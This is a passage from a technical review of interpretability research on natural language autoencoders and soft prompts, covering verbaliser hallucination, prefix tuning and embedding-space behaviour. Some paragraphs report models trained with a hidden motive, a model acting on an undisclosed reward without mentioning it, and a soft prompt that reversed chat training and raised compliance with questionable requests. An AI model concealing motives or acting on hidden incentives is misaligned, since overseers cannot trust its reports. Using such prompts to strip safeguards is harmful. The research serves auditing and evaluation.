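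It is also unclear how much of the recovered part the description expresses. Since the reconstructor is most of a language model, it could recompute the hidden state almost exactly from a description that quoted the whole text and explained nothing. The verbaliser sometimes quotes sentences, but it can't copy everything, because the texts were longer than its limit. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an analysis by Audrey Anurin, who concluded that much of the reconstruction quality of the open models' autoencoders comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt.

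Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly ruled out another explanation, that the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code that only looks like English. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the share only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

### A description can fit without being true

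Verbalisers often invent details. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, a description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than names and quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

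Anyone with the original text can catch this kind of error. Claims about what the model is planning, or why, are much harder to check. Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the method's standard of success. They imagine a description in which a hidden state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to locate the vector. The second half could then be replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction. Reconstruction alone can't expose the false claim, but changing the hidden state and watching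 the model's behaviour could.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to answer this. When they deleted claims from descriptions, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, but losing a false claim related to the text hurt more than losing an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this order if the reconstructor rewarded closeness to the topic rather than truth. The effects were noisy, and all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment does not test claims about the model's reasoning.

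Denamganaï measured the problem on an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B by having the reconstructor turn different descriptions into vectors and checking which was closest to the real hidden state. The verbaliser's description was closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed in a single claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the verbaliser's description was closer only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 47 to 73 per cent. A single false claim increased the reconstruction's angular error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

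This result probably makes the descriptions look somewhat worse than they are. Denamganaï assumed that the verbaliser's original description was true, but if the verbaliser had invented a claim, neither the original nor the altered version was right, and the reconstructor had nothing to detect. The hidden state may also not distinguish trademark from copyright. The test covers only claims about the text, using one autoencoder and 35 conversations.

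Zhang and Turner avoid these problems in a different experiment, reported in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* They began the training with entirely implausible statements in place of Claude's guesses. After reinforcement learning, 99.3 per cent of the verbaliser's statements were still implausible, but according to Denamganaï the verbaliser recovered 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary version. Recovering a high share of the variance therefore does little to guarantee that individual sentences are true. The plausibility of the ordinary descriptions must come largely from the summaries used at the start.

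### Telling reading from guessing

A description counts as a reading of a hidden state only if it depends on something in that state that the describing model couldn't have worked out from the text or remembered from its own training. Anthropic's most striking result doesn't quite meet this standard. The company trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, and an AI auditor with an autoencoder uncovered it in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the motive. The autoencoder is useful for auditing, but this result doesn't show how much of the motive was in the hidden states.

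In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the method to differences between the hidden states of Taboo models and those of the models they were made from. They recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models. Subtracting the original model's hidden states should remove much of what comes from the text.

The cleanest test would hold the text fixed and change only the hidden state. Gong and colleagues run a version of this test on their phrase lens. They keep the list of candidate phrases the same, swap the hidden state and check that the ranking changes accordingly. Denamganaï proposes steering a model into two different internal states over an identical transcript, so that anyone with only the transcript could do no better than chance at telling them apart. It would also help to score descriptions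 with a reconstructor that wasn't trained alongside the verbaliser, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does, though this guards better against private codes than against false claims.

Researchers can also edit a description and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but disclosed in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's descriptions, reconstructed vectors from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the hidden state. Odd answers became much more common, and adding a random vector had less effect. The setup was fragile and couldn't be reproduced on the public version of the model, but the edit is informative because it changed the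 model's choice without naming the new answer. Šekrst and Geld accept that the hidden state affects the choice, but note that it could represent the task's instructions just as well as a belief about rewards.

### How much survives translation

Recovering a 0.6 to 0.8 share of the variance supports the format claim less than it appears to. Every hidden state in these experiments came from a text, so there was always some text that would make a model produce it again. The autoencoder results also show that a description of a few hundred tokens can recover most of the variance, and that French works nearly as well as English. This fits the evidence from multi-token concepts that the units are meanings rather than tokens. The descriptions recover far more variance than the J-space does, but the comparison is uneven because the reconstructor can run many layers of computation on a sentence, while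 a J-space reconstruction is only a sum of fixed vectors.

Little is known about the remainder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that some information can't be put into words, such as a planted behaviour's trigger that a model can't report even when other techniques detect it. The character count that Sonnet 4.5 keeps outside the J-space when it breaks lines may be another example.

The describing model clearly causes some omissions, so a word's absence from a description is poor evidence that the hidden state lacks it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on Taboo models that hinted at a secret word. An ordinary oracle named the word 94 per cent of the time, far more often than in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, perhaps because these models were trained only on the game. An oracle trained on a model with the same secret named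 it only 35 per cent of the time, and one trained on a model with a different secret 71 per cent. Simple probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it.

Another way to study the remainder is to replace the original hidden state with a reconstruction and see what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They changed the planned rhyme in the description from "rabbit" to "mouse", then replaced the hidden state with a reconstruction from the edited description. When they did this in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning, the model consistently wrote "mouse". In Opus 4.6 the replacement had no such effect, but adding the difference between the reconstructions from the edited and original descriptions to the original hidden state changed the rhyme about half the time.

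## Optimising input vectors instead of words

An activation oracle receives vectors that a model has computed from some text. A soft prompt is also a sequence of input vectors, but they aren't computed from text. Gradient descent adjusts them directly until the model does a chosen task well. If the input claim is right, and a model can use only what tokens could express, soft prompts should achieve nothing that a well-chosen word prompt couldn't.

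### Training a soft prompt

Suppose we have a few thousand film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and want a model to label new ones without changing its weights. The procedure is:

1. Put $k$ vectors in front of the embeddings of a review. Each is as long as a token embedding, and its starting values can be random numbers or the embedding of a real token.
2. Run the model and compute the loss, which is high if the correct label gets a low probability.
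3. Take one step of gradient descent on the $k$ vectors and leave the weights alone. The gradient comes from backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the loss to the input.
4. Repeat with other reviews.

With $P$ for the $k$ vectors, $E(x_n)$ for the embeddings of review $n$ and $y_n$ for its label, the loss over $N$ reviews is

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p\big(y_n \mid P,\,E(x_n)\big).$$

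Cramming a text into a vector works in the same way, except that the loss comes from a single text. A soft prompt has to work on reviews that weren't in the training set. A soft prompt of twenty vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, has 81,920 trainable values, equal to about 0.001 per cent of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model.

In the toy model, a soft prompt can do something that no word prompt can. The model continues "the cat" with "sat" 84 per cent of the time and with "cat" only 4 per cent of the time. To make "cat" more likely, we can put one trainable vector in front of the text. If the vector starts as the embedding of "sat", (−1, −1), gradient descent first lowers both numbers. If the vector is (−6, −6), attention averages the three input vectors to (−1.67, −1.67), and the final vector is (−1.17, −0.17). The scores are then −1.17 for "the", 1.08 for "cat" and −1.33 for "sat",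 which gives "cat" a probability of 84 per cent.

Putting the word "sat" in front moves the average in the same direction, but never past (−1, −1). It takes nine copies of "sat" to make "cat" the most likely next token. No prompt made of the toy model's three tokens, however long, raises the probability of "cat" above 57 per cent. Real models rescale vectors before using them, so making a vector very long helps less, but gradient descent can still find directions that no token's vector has.

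### Prompt tuning on T5

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) called this method prompt tuning and tested it on T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion weights. They trained a separate prompt, normally 100 vectors long, for each of the eight English comprehension tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark.

With small models, soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The gap shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights, even though a soft prompt had over 20,000 times fewer trainable values. Prompts for the largest model scored 90.5 out of 100 on average.

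The other choices also mattered less in larger models. Most models needed more than one vector to do well, though going beyond 20 added little. The largest model did well with one. Smaller models did best when the vectors started as embeddings of the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and worst when they started with random values, but the starting point made no difference in the largest model.

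A soft prompt couldn't always override what a frozen model had learned in training. Google had originally trained T5 to fill gaps in text marked by special tokens, so it had never continued ordinary text. With soft prompts, several mid-sized versions scored zero on many tasks because they copied parts of the question or returned nothing. Lester and colleagues therefore trained T5 further on ordinary text before freezing it, and prompt tuning then worked reliably.

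Freezing the weights can also help a model answer questions from a different source than its training data. After training on questions about Wikipedia, a model with a soft prompt scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, while a fully fine-tuned model scored 54.3. On five other collections, the two methods scored within two points of each other. A soft prompt has fewer values to adjust, so it may be less likely to pick up quirks of its training data.

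A T5 model with a soft prompt beat GPT-3, a model over 220 times its size, which had a few examples written into its prompt. But the soft prompt was trained on the full training set, and the two models differed in much more than their prompts, so the same T5 model might have done as well with a better prompt written in words.

### Vectors at every layer, and among the words

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning are related methods with confusingly similar names. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) puts trainable vectors in front of the text at every layer, whereas prompt tuning puts them only at the input and lets each layer compute what the next one receives at those positions. In a 32-layer model, prefix tuning would need about 2.6 million values for 20 positions, instead of 81,920.

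Performance rose with prefix length up to 200 positions for summarising and 10 for turning tables into text, then fell slightly. When Li and Liang trained only the input vectors, performance dropped sharply, and they concluded that input vectors weren't expressive enough. Lester and colleagues found that input vectors were enough for large models. Model size may explain the disagreement, but Li and Liang also used different models and asked them to write longer texts.

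Prefix tuning is harder to train, so Li and Liang computed the prefix from other trainable values instead of adjusting it directly. They could discard those values after training. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, consider this step a key reason prefix tuning can match full fine-tuning. They argue that it makes the prefix's keys and values share a structure, so training needs fewer examples.

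Liu and colleagues introduced P-tuning in 2021. It also trains only input vectors, but places them among the words of the text in hand-designed patterns. According to Lester and colleagues, it did well on SuperGLUE only when the model's weights were trained too. P-tuning v2, from 2022, is closer to prefix tuning because it acts on the inner layers.

### Soft prompts in 2025 and 2026

The T5 results date from before developers routinely trained models to follow written instructions, so they are a poor guide to how soft prompts compare with ordinary prompting today. An ordinary prompt needs no training or access to the model's internals, and anyone can read it. Training a soft prompt requires the model's weights, and using it requires a way to feed in vectors, which users of commercial chatbots don't normally have.

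Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the other main alternative, changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + BA$, where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ a short, wide one, and trains only $B$ and $A$. The smallest such change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains 8,192 values, so ten of them train as many values as a 20-vector prompt, 81,920. The product $BA$ can be added to the weights once, after training, so LoRA doesn't slow the model down. A soft prompt adds positions that the model has to process with every text, but it lets one copy of the model serve many tasks at once, each with its own small prompt.

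Soft prompts remain in use. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a prevalent and lightweight way to adapt language models. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better way to train them, but lists interpretation and generalisation across tasks as continuing problems. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) compares soft prompts, token prompts and LoRA directly, but uses small networks that predict coin flips. Its results are useful for understanding the methods, but not for ranking them on current models.

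### What a prefix does to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argue that soft prompts and prefixes are less powerful than fine-tuning because of how attention works. Without a prefix, an attention head at position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{r} e^{q_i \cdot k_r}},$$

where $q_i$ is the query and $k_j$ the key, suitably scaled. A prefix vector $s$ in front of the text has a key of its own, $k_s$. This adds one term, $e^{q_i \cdot k_s}$, to the denominator and changes nothing in the numerators. If the prefix gets a share $\alpha_i$ of the attention, then every other weight shrinks by the same factor:

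$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij}.$$

Suppose the head gives "salad" a weight of 0.75 and "the" a weight of 0.25. A prefix that takes 40 per cent of the attention leaves 0.45 and 0.15, which is still three to one. No prefix can make this head attend more to "the" than to "salad". If $r_i$ is what the head gathered without the prefix, it now gathers

$$r'_i = \alpha_i\,W_V s + (1-\alpha_i)\,r_i .$$

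The prefix therefore shrinks the original result and adds a vector in a fixed direction, $W_V s$. The text affects only how much of that vector the head adds. In the toy model, the soft vector received a third of the attention and added (−2, −2), which was enough to change the answer. With several prefix vectors, the head can add any mixture of several directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that heads divided attention among trained prefix vectors in nearly the same way for every input.

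This argument applies strictly only within one layer. The next layer receives vectors that the prefix has already shifted. Leaving out the feed-forward parts and the residual stream, and writing $\mu$ for $W_V s$ and $H$ for the next layer's query and key matrices combined, the attention score there is

$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu + (1-\alpha_i)\alpha_j\, r_i^{\top}H\mu + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^{\top}H r_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\, r_i^{\top}H r_j .$$

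The third term depends on the content of position $j$, so a prefix can make the next layer attend more to, for example, large numbers. Only the last term, which is the original score scaled down, depends on the contents of both positions together. Fine-tuning can change the matrix that compares them, but a prefix can't.

### Old skills and new tasks

To find out whether this matters in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on number puzzles and then tried to teach them something else with a prefix:

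| What the model had learned | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% |
| Ascending, descending, adding 1, adding 2 | Any one of these four | 90–98% |
| The same four | Sorting in ascending order and adding 1 | 93% |
| The same four | Counting how often each number occurs | 1% |

The model in the first row had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix couldn't reverse this. Full fine-tuning could, and reached 85 per cent. In the second row, nothing in the input indicated which of the four tasks to do, so before tuning the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel, and that the vector added by the prefix selects one.

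In a four-layer model, LoRA learned the counting task with 92 per cent accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored zero. The prefix therefore didn't fail because the task was hard in itself or because it lacked capacity. A prefix seems able to elicit and combine skills that a model already has, but not to add a new one.

These are toy problems, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the results extend to large models, which have many more skills to combine. In the first version of the paper, they called prefix tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but by the April 2024 version they had changed this to "potentially less expressive". They had also gone from saying that these methods cannot learn tasks requiring new attention patterns to saying that they may not be able to.

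Their next paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), proves that prefix tuning a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function. This is compatible with the equations above because, although one prefix vector can add only one direction, a head with a great many can attend to different ones for different inputs and use the prefix as a table of stored answers. The paper also gives bounds on how long the prefix must be for a given precision. But the proof shows only that a suitable head and prefix exist. Gradient descent may not find such a prefix for an ordinary model, and with the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues trained earlier, the attention given to each prefix vector hardly varied with the input.

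### More choices than words allow

In theory, vectors can also control a model more fully than words can, though this comparison leaves out fine-tuning. A toy model receives one instruction token and one user token, and replies with one token. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 possible rules for which reply follows each user token, but the three possible instruction tokens can select at most three of them. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single instruction vector can select any rule, because the vector contains the reply to each user token.

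Yu and colleagues prove a more general limit on word prompts. For some sets of questions, every transformer with fixed weights has sets of answers that no prompt of practical length can produce, where practical means no longer than a fixed power of the length of the answers. The limit arises because there are too few prompts. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are roughly $V^n$ prompts of $n$ tokens, but $V^N$ ways to answer $N$ questions with one token each, so if there are more questions than prompt tokens, most sets of answers have no prompt. Earlier work had shown that soft prompts can make a suitable transformer memorise any finite set of answers.

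These results count against the input claim in principle, but most of the answer sets that words cannot produce are arbitrary lists that nobody would want. The proofs also rely on transformers built for them. In a real model, the difference is smaller but still present. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different continuations. They found 46,812 by varying a single input vector, and that search was not exhaustive.

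Genewein and colleagues compared soft and word prompts on a task where the ideal behaviour is known exactly. They trained a one-layer transformer to predict flips of a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly at random for each sequence. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best estimate of the chance of heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, and a well-trained network comes close to this. They then looked for a six-input prompt that would prepare the model for a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time.

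The only tokens are heads and tails, so a word prompt is a short record of flips. One head in six flips leads to an estimate of 2/8, or 25 per cent, for heads, and three heads in the next four flips would raise it to 42 per cent. The ideal prediction is 20 per cent regardless of the flips. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 possible six-flip prompts, and even the best fell short of the ideal. Six soft vectors achieved ideal predictions, but not when they were restricted to blends of the two token embeddings.

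However, a longer record of flips would also have worked. After 200 heads in 1,000 flips, the estimate is close to 20 per cent, and a few more flips barely change it. The soft prompt seems to have packed a lot of evidence into six positions. This is an advantage over word prompts of the same length, but it doesn't show that the model used something tokens couldn't express.

The soft prompt failed when half the sequences came from a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time and half from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. No record of flips can prepare the model for this mixture, because more evidence narrows its estimate to a single value, and it didn't learn to form an estimate with two separate peaks. Soft vectors could in theory have overcome this limit, but they didn't. Changing the weights could solve the problem. The result agrees with Petrov and colleagues' conclusion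 that a prompt, soft or not, mostly selects from what the model learned in training.

### How much one vector can carry

The crammed vectors that Kuratov and colleagues made give an idea of how much information a soft prompt could supply at most. The limit varies a great deal between models:

| Model | Tokens of book text | Tokens of random words | Reduction in uncertainty for books |
|---|---|---|---|
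| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 bits |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 bits |

Vector length doesn't explain the differences between models. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B are similar in size and their vectors could in theory hold similar amounts of text, but Llama recovered about three times as much. Pythia-2.8B recovered only 128 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better training lets a model use more of a vector's capacity. The models did about as well on fan fiction published after October 2024 as on old books they had probably seen in training, so familiarity with the text hardly mattered.

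For each model, one vector can remove up to a roughly fixed number of bits of uncertainty about a text. If the model's uncertainty is below that limit, one vector is enough to reproduce the text. If it is above, the vector removes about that many bits and leaves the rest. For Llama-3.2-1B, a text with 3,000 bits of uncertainty would still have about 880 left.

The number of tokens that can be stored grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens from sixteen vectors, compared with 8,192 if each vector had held as much as the first. If capacity also grew in proportion in Llama-3.1-8B, a 20-vector prompt could supply about 97,000 bits, compared with at most 340 bits from 20 word tokens.

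A soft prompt will probably use much less than this. Training optimises a crammed vector only to make the model produce the right tokens in the right order, so the vector need not represent the text's content in a form the model could use to answer a question. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the vectors mean and whether they are useful in other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues found that such vectors made answers to multiple-choice questions worse, which suggests that they mostly aren't useful in other tasks.

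### Counting vectors to measure a capability

If a prompt fails to get a model to do something, the model may lack the ability, or the prompt may have been the wrong one. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes using soft prompts to tell how accessible an ability is. Let $L(n)$ be the loss on a task after training a prompt of $n$ vectors. The "conditional distance" to the ability is the smallest $n$ that brings the loss down to a chosen threshold $T$:

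$$C = \min\{\,n : L(n) \le T\,\}.$$

If there is no natural threshold, researchers can look for the point where adding another vector no longer makes a meaningful difference. An ability is more accessible if one vector brings it out than if it takes hundreds. The method is meant for safety testing, where a model might have a dangerous ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal, and might even be concealing it.

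Nordby, an independent researcher, tried this on small Pythia models. The losses are comparable only within a row:

| Task | Weights | No prompt | 1 vector | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one token forever | 410M | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token phrase | 410M | 15.5 | 2.82 | 0.557 | 0.002 |
| Find a path through a grid | 410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
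| Predict chess moves | 160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predict ordinary text | 410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The order makes sense because repetition is easy to bring out, while chess performance was still improving slightly at 1,024 vectors, where the loss was 0.91. Even then, the model struggled to produce legal moves, so the prompt had probably combined parts of other skills rather than uncovered an existing ability to play chess. No prompt improved the prediction of ordinary text, which is what the models were trained to do.

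In another test, a soft prompt largely reversed the chat training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Without prompts, the gap between the chat model's loss on ordinary text and the original model's was 0.025. When both models had 64-vector prompts, the gap shrank to 0.009. The chat model also became more willing to comply with questionable requests. This fits the view that chat training often leaves the earlier behaviour easy to recover.

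The exact counts are less reliable than the order. Nordby had one graphics card and stopped most runs before the loss had settled, which may be why 64 vectors did worse than 16 on the grid task. For the grid and chess tasks, a small trained network generated each vector from extra information, such as the players' ratings, so those vectors aren't equivalent to the fixed ones in the other rows. Even a distance of one can correspond to a lot of instruction, since a single vector can encode 80 tokens of book text in Pythia-160M.

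A low count also doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts could turn even untrained transformers with random weights into good predictors of coin flips. These networks had learned nothing, so the prompt must have produced the behaviour by using whatever the random weights happened to compute. This may be less of a problem for more complex tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prefix tuning to test what GPT-2 had learned, and on a copy with random weights the prefix did little better than always giving the most common answer. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of a result comes from the prompt alone.

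## What input vectors that match no token mean to a model

Soft prompts can work even on untrained networks. Genewein and colleagues explain that this is because the vectors push the activations to values that no token could produce. A vector can therefore have a useful effect without meaning anything to the network.

In a trained model, the embedding of "France" does have a meaning, at least in the sense that it affects the output consistently, and in ways that fit the word, across many different texts. According to one argument for the input claim, a vector that matches no token can't have this kind of meaning:

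1. During training, a language model receives only token embeddings as input.
2. A neural network is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data.
3. So vectors between or outside the token embeddings mean nothing to the model.

In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a cautious version of this argument. They expect the space between tokens to be "highly jagged and unruly" because the model never learns anything about it.

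The first premise is true of models that take only text. The second is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't specify how close the resemblance has to be. In Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, for example, Llama-2 could usually use input vectors of a kind it had never received in training.

### Halfway between two countries

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a direct test of vectors that lie between tokens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

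$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They used 16 pairs of countries with single-token names and 40 sentences, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer they measured how far the hidden state $h$ at that position had moved from the one that pure B produces, $h_B$, towards the one that pure A produces, $h_A$:

$$s = \frac{(h-h_B)\cdot(h_A-h_B)}{\|h_A-h_B\|^2}$$

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If the layers only added and averaged, $s$ would always equal $\alpha$. In the toy model, with a mixture of "cat" (B) and "the" (A) as the only input, $\alpha$ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give final shares of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, so even one neuron makes $s$ differ slightly from $\alpha$.

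In the early layers of the real model, the share followed the mixture fairly closely. Between about 21 and 42 per cent of the depth, the range of $\alpha$ over which the share rose from 0.1 to 0.9 shrank steeply. From about 38 per cent, the share stayed near 0 or near 1 and jumped from one to the other at a threshold value of $\alpha$.

The researchers also looked at individual sentences at the value of $\alpha$ where the input was most ambiguous. In the early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. Halfway through the model, the J-space part of the hidden state had mostly settled on one country or the other, but the rest of the hidden state often had not. Somewhat deeper, the rest had mostly settled too. The same mixture could settle on different countries in different sentences.

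This is evidence against the argument's conclusion, since the model doesn't treat a mixture as noise. But it fits a weaker version of the input claim, that a model can use a mixture only by turning it into one of its components. Training may have encouraged this, because ordinary text names a single country in that position.

However, $s$ measures only the position along the line between two hidden states. A hidden state could move far from that line, towards a third meaning, and still have an $s$ of 0 or 1. By 38 per cent of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens ranked one of the two countries highly even for the most ambiguous mixtures, so a third meaning probably didn't replace both countries, though it could have been present alongside one of them.

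### Meanings of their own

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, report that such third meanings exist. They gave mixed embeddings to several open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral, and found that the models treat points between two tokens as meaning something distinct from either. They consider this surprising because the models had received almost no such vectors in training.

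The two studies may be compatible. A sentence about a single destination has room for only one country, while a midpoint between two other words might keep what they have in common. It would help to repeat Gurnee and colleagues' measurement on many kinds of word pairs, and to check for movement away from the line as well as along it. Whether a model can reason usefully with mixtures is a separate question.

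In a second set of experiments, Marro and colleagues kept the token embeddings but gave each token a "duration" $d_k$, which multiplies its weight in attention:

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_k d_k\, e^{q_t \cdot k_k}\, v_k}{\sum_k d_k\, e^{q_t \cdot k_k}}$$

Marro and colleagues use a version of attention in which each token has a duration. When every duration is 1, it is the same as ordinary attention. They asked Llama-3-8B how many fruits the sentence "apple apple apple apple" mentions. As they shortened the durations of the four words, the most likely answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 such counting tasks, the models gave 190 per cent more distinct answers than they would have if duration made no difference. The researchers conclude that models, unlike people, have a notion of half a token.

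Attention weights offer a simpler explanation. Suppose each "apple" has a weight of 1 before normalisation and the rest of the text has a total weight of 4. Four apples then get half the attention. At half duration they get 2 out of 6, or a third, the same as two ordinary apples. Apart from information about word positions, later parts of the text receive the same input in both cases, so we should expect the answer "2". The experiment shows that a model responds sensibly when attention weights vary smoothly, but it doesn't test unfamiliar input vectors, because every vector in it is the embedding of a real token.

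### Vectors outside the cloud of tokens

In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (2023), Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found that soft prompts occupy different regions of embedding space from natural language, so they need not lie between tokens. They warn that comparing soft prompts with text may therefore be misleading, and that someone could manipulate a model with prompts nobody can read.

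Input vectors that match no token are a case of distribution shift, where a model's inputs differ from those it was trained on. Soft prompts like those of Lester and colleagues consist of such vectors, yet they work well on texts that weren't used to train the prompts. This conflicts with the second premise, according to which distribution shift should make the model unreliable.

A defender of the premise could reply that gradient descent finds rare exceptions, and that most vectors in those regions would still be useless or harmful. That may be right, and even some carefully optimised vectors do harm, such as the crammed ones that Tarasov and colleagues tested. The premise is probably a fair warning about arbitrary vectors, but it is too weak to support the argument's conclusion, which is about all vectors in those regions.

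### Pictures as input vectors

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, routinely use input vectors that match no token. A vision encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector, and another component maps that vector into the language model's embedding space. The mapped vectors take up positions in the input, as words do.

Vectors computed from image patches come to resemble words as they pass through a model's layers. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that applied the logit lens at the positions of image patches. The lens returned the names of objects in the corresponding part of the picture, and its readings became easier to interpret in later layers.

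Veikherman and colleagues used the same idea to find out why such models make mistakes. For a picture of a yellow car, they looked at the positions that cover the car and counted how many other colour words the lens ranked below "yellow" at each layer. A simple classifier used these counts to predict whether the hidden states contained evidence for the right colour. Combined with a similar test for the object, it scored 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The picture comes before the question in the input, so the words in the question can't have affected the hidden states at these positions.

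In an estimated 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70 per cent of Qwen's, the hidden states contained the evidence but the model failed to use it. Under the study's assumptions about the classifier's mistakes, the true figures are at least 77.5 and 61 per cent. Increasing the attention on the relevant object corrected errors twice as often where the classifier had found evidence as where it had not. These vectors can therefore contain readable information that the model often doesn't use.

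Image inputs show that a transformer can work with vectors that match no token. But they don't refute the argument for the input claim, because that argument's first premise doesn't apply to models trained on pictures. Veikherman and colleagues also tested only colour, material and shape, which a text prompt could have described.

### Reading a soft prompt by its nearest tokens

The obvious way to look for meaning in a soft prompt is nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector with the closest token embedding. Lester and colleagues tried this on their T5 prompts, measuring closeness by the angle between vectors. The five tokens nearest to a trained vector often had closely related meanings, as with "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens nearest to random vectors didn't form such clusters.

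Some of the words also fitted the task. If a vector started out as the embedding of an answer such as "positive", that word was often still among its nearest tokens after training. The vector may not have moved far, but the answers also appeared near vectors that had started elsewhere. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, words like "science" and "technology" were common among the nearest tokens, and about a fifth of the questions were about nature or science. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may prepare the model for a subject area. But the sequences of nearest tokens made little sense, and in long prompts several vectors often had the same nearest token.

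In other cases, even the individual words are unhelpful. A researcher's project page, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, lists the nearest tokens for a soft prompt that makes a model write concisely. They include "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals" and a Korean word for "became". The cosine similarities are around 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so none of these tokens is close.

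A soft vector can also behave differently from the token it most closely matches. In the toy model, the soft vector (−6, −6) points in the same direction as the embedding of "sat", (−1, −1), and "sat" is also the nearest token by distance. The model gives "cat" a probability of 84 per cent when the soft vector is placed in front of "the cat", but only 12 per cent when "sat" is placed there instead.

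### Prompt waywardness

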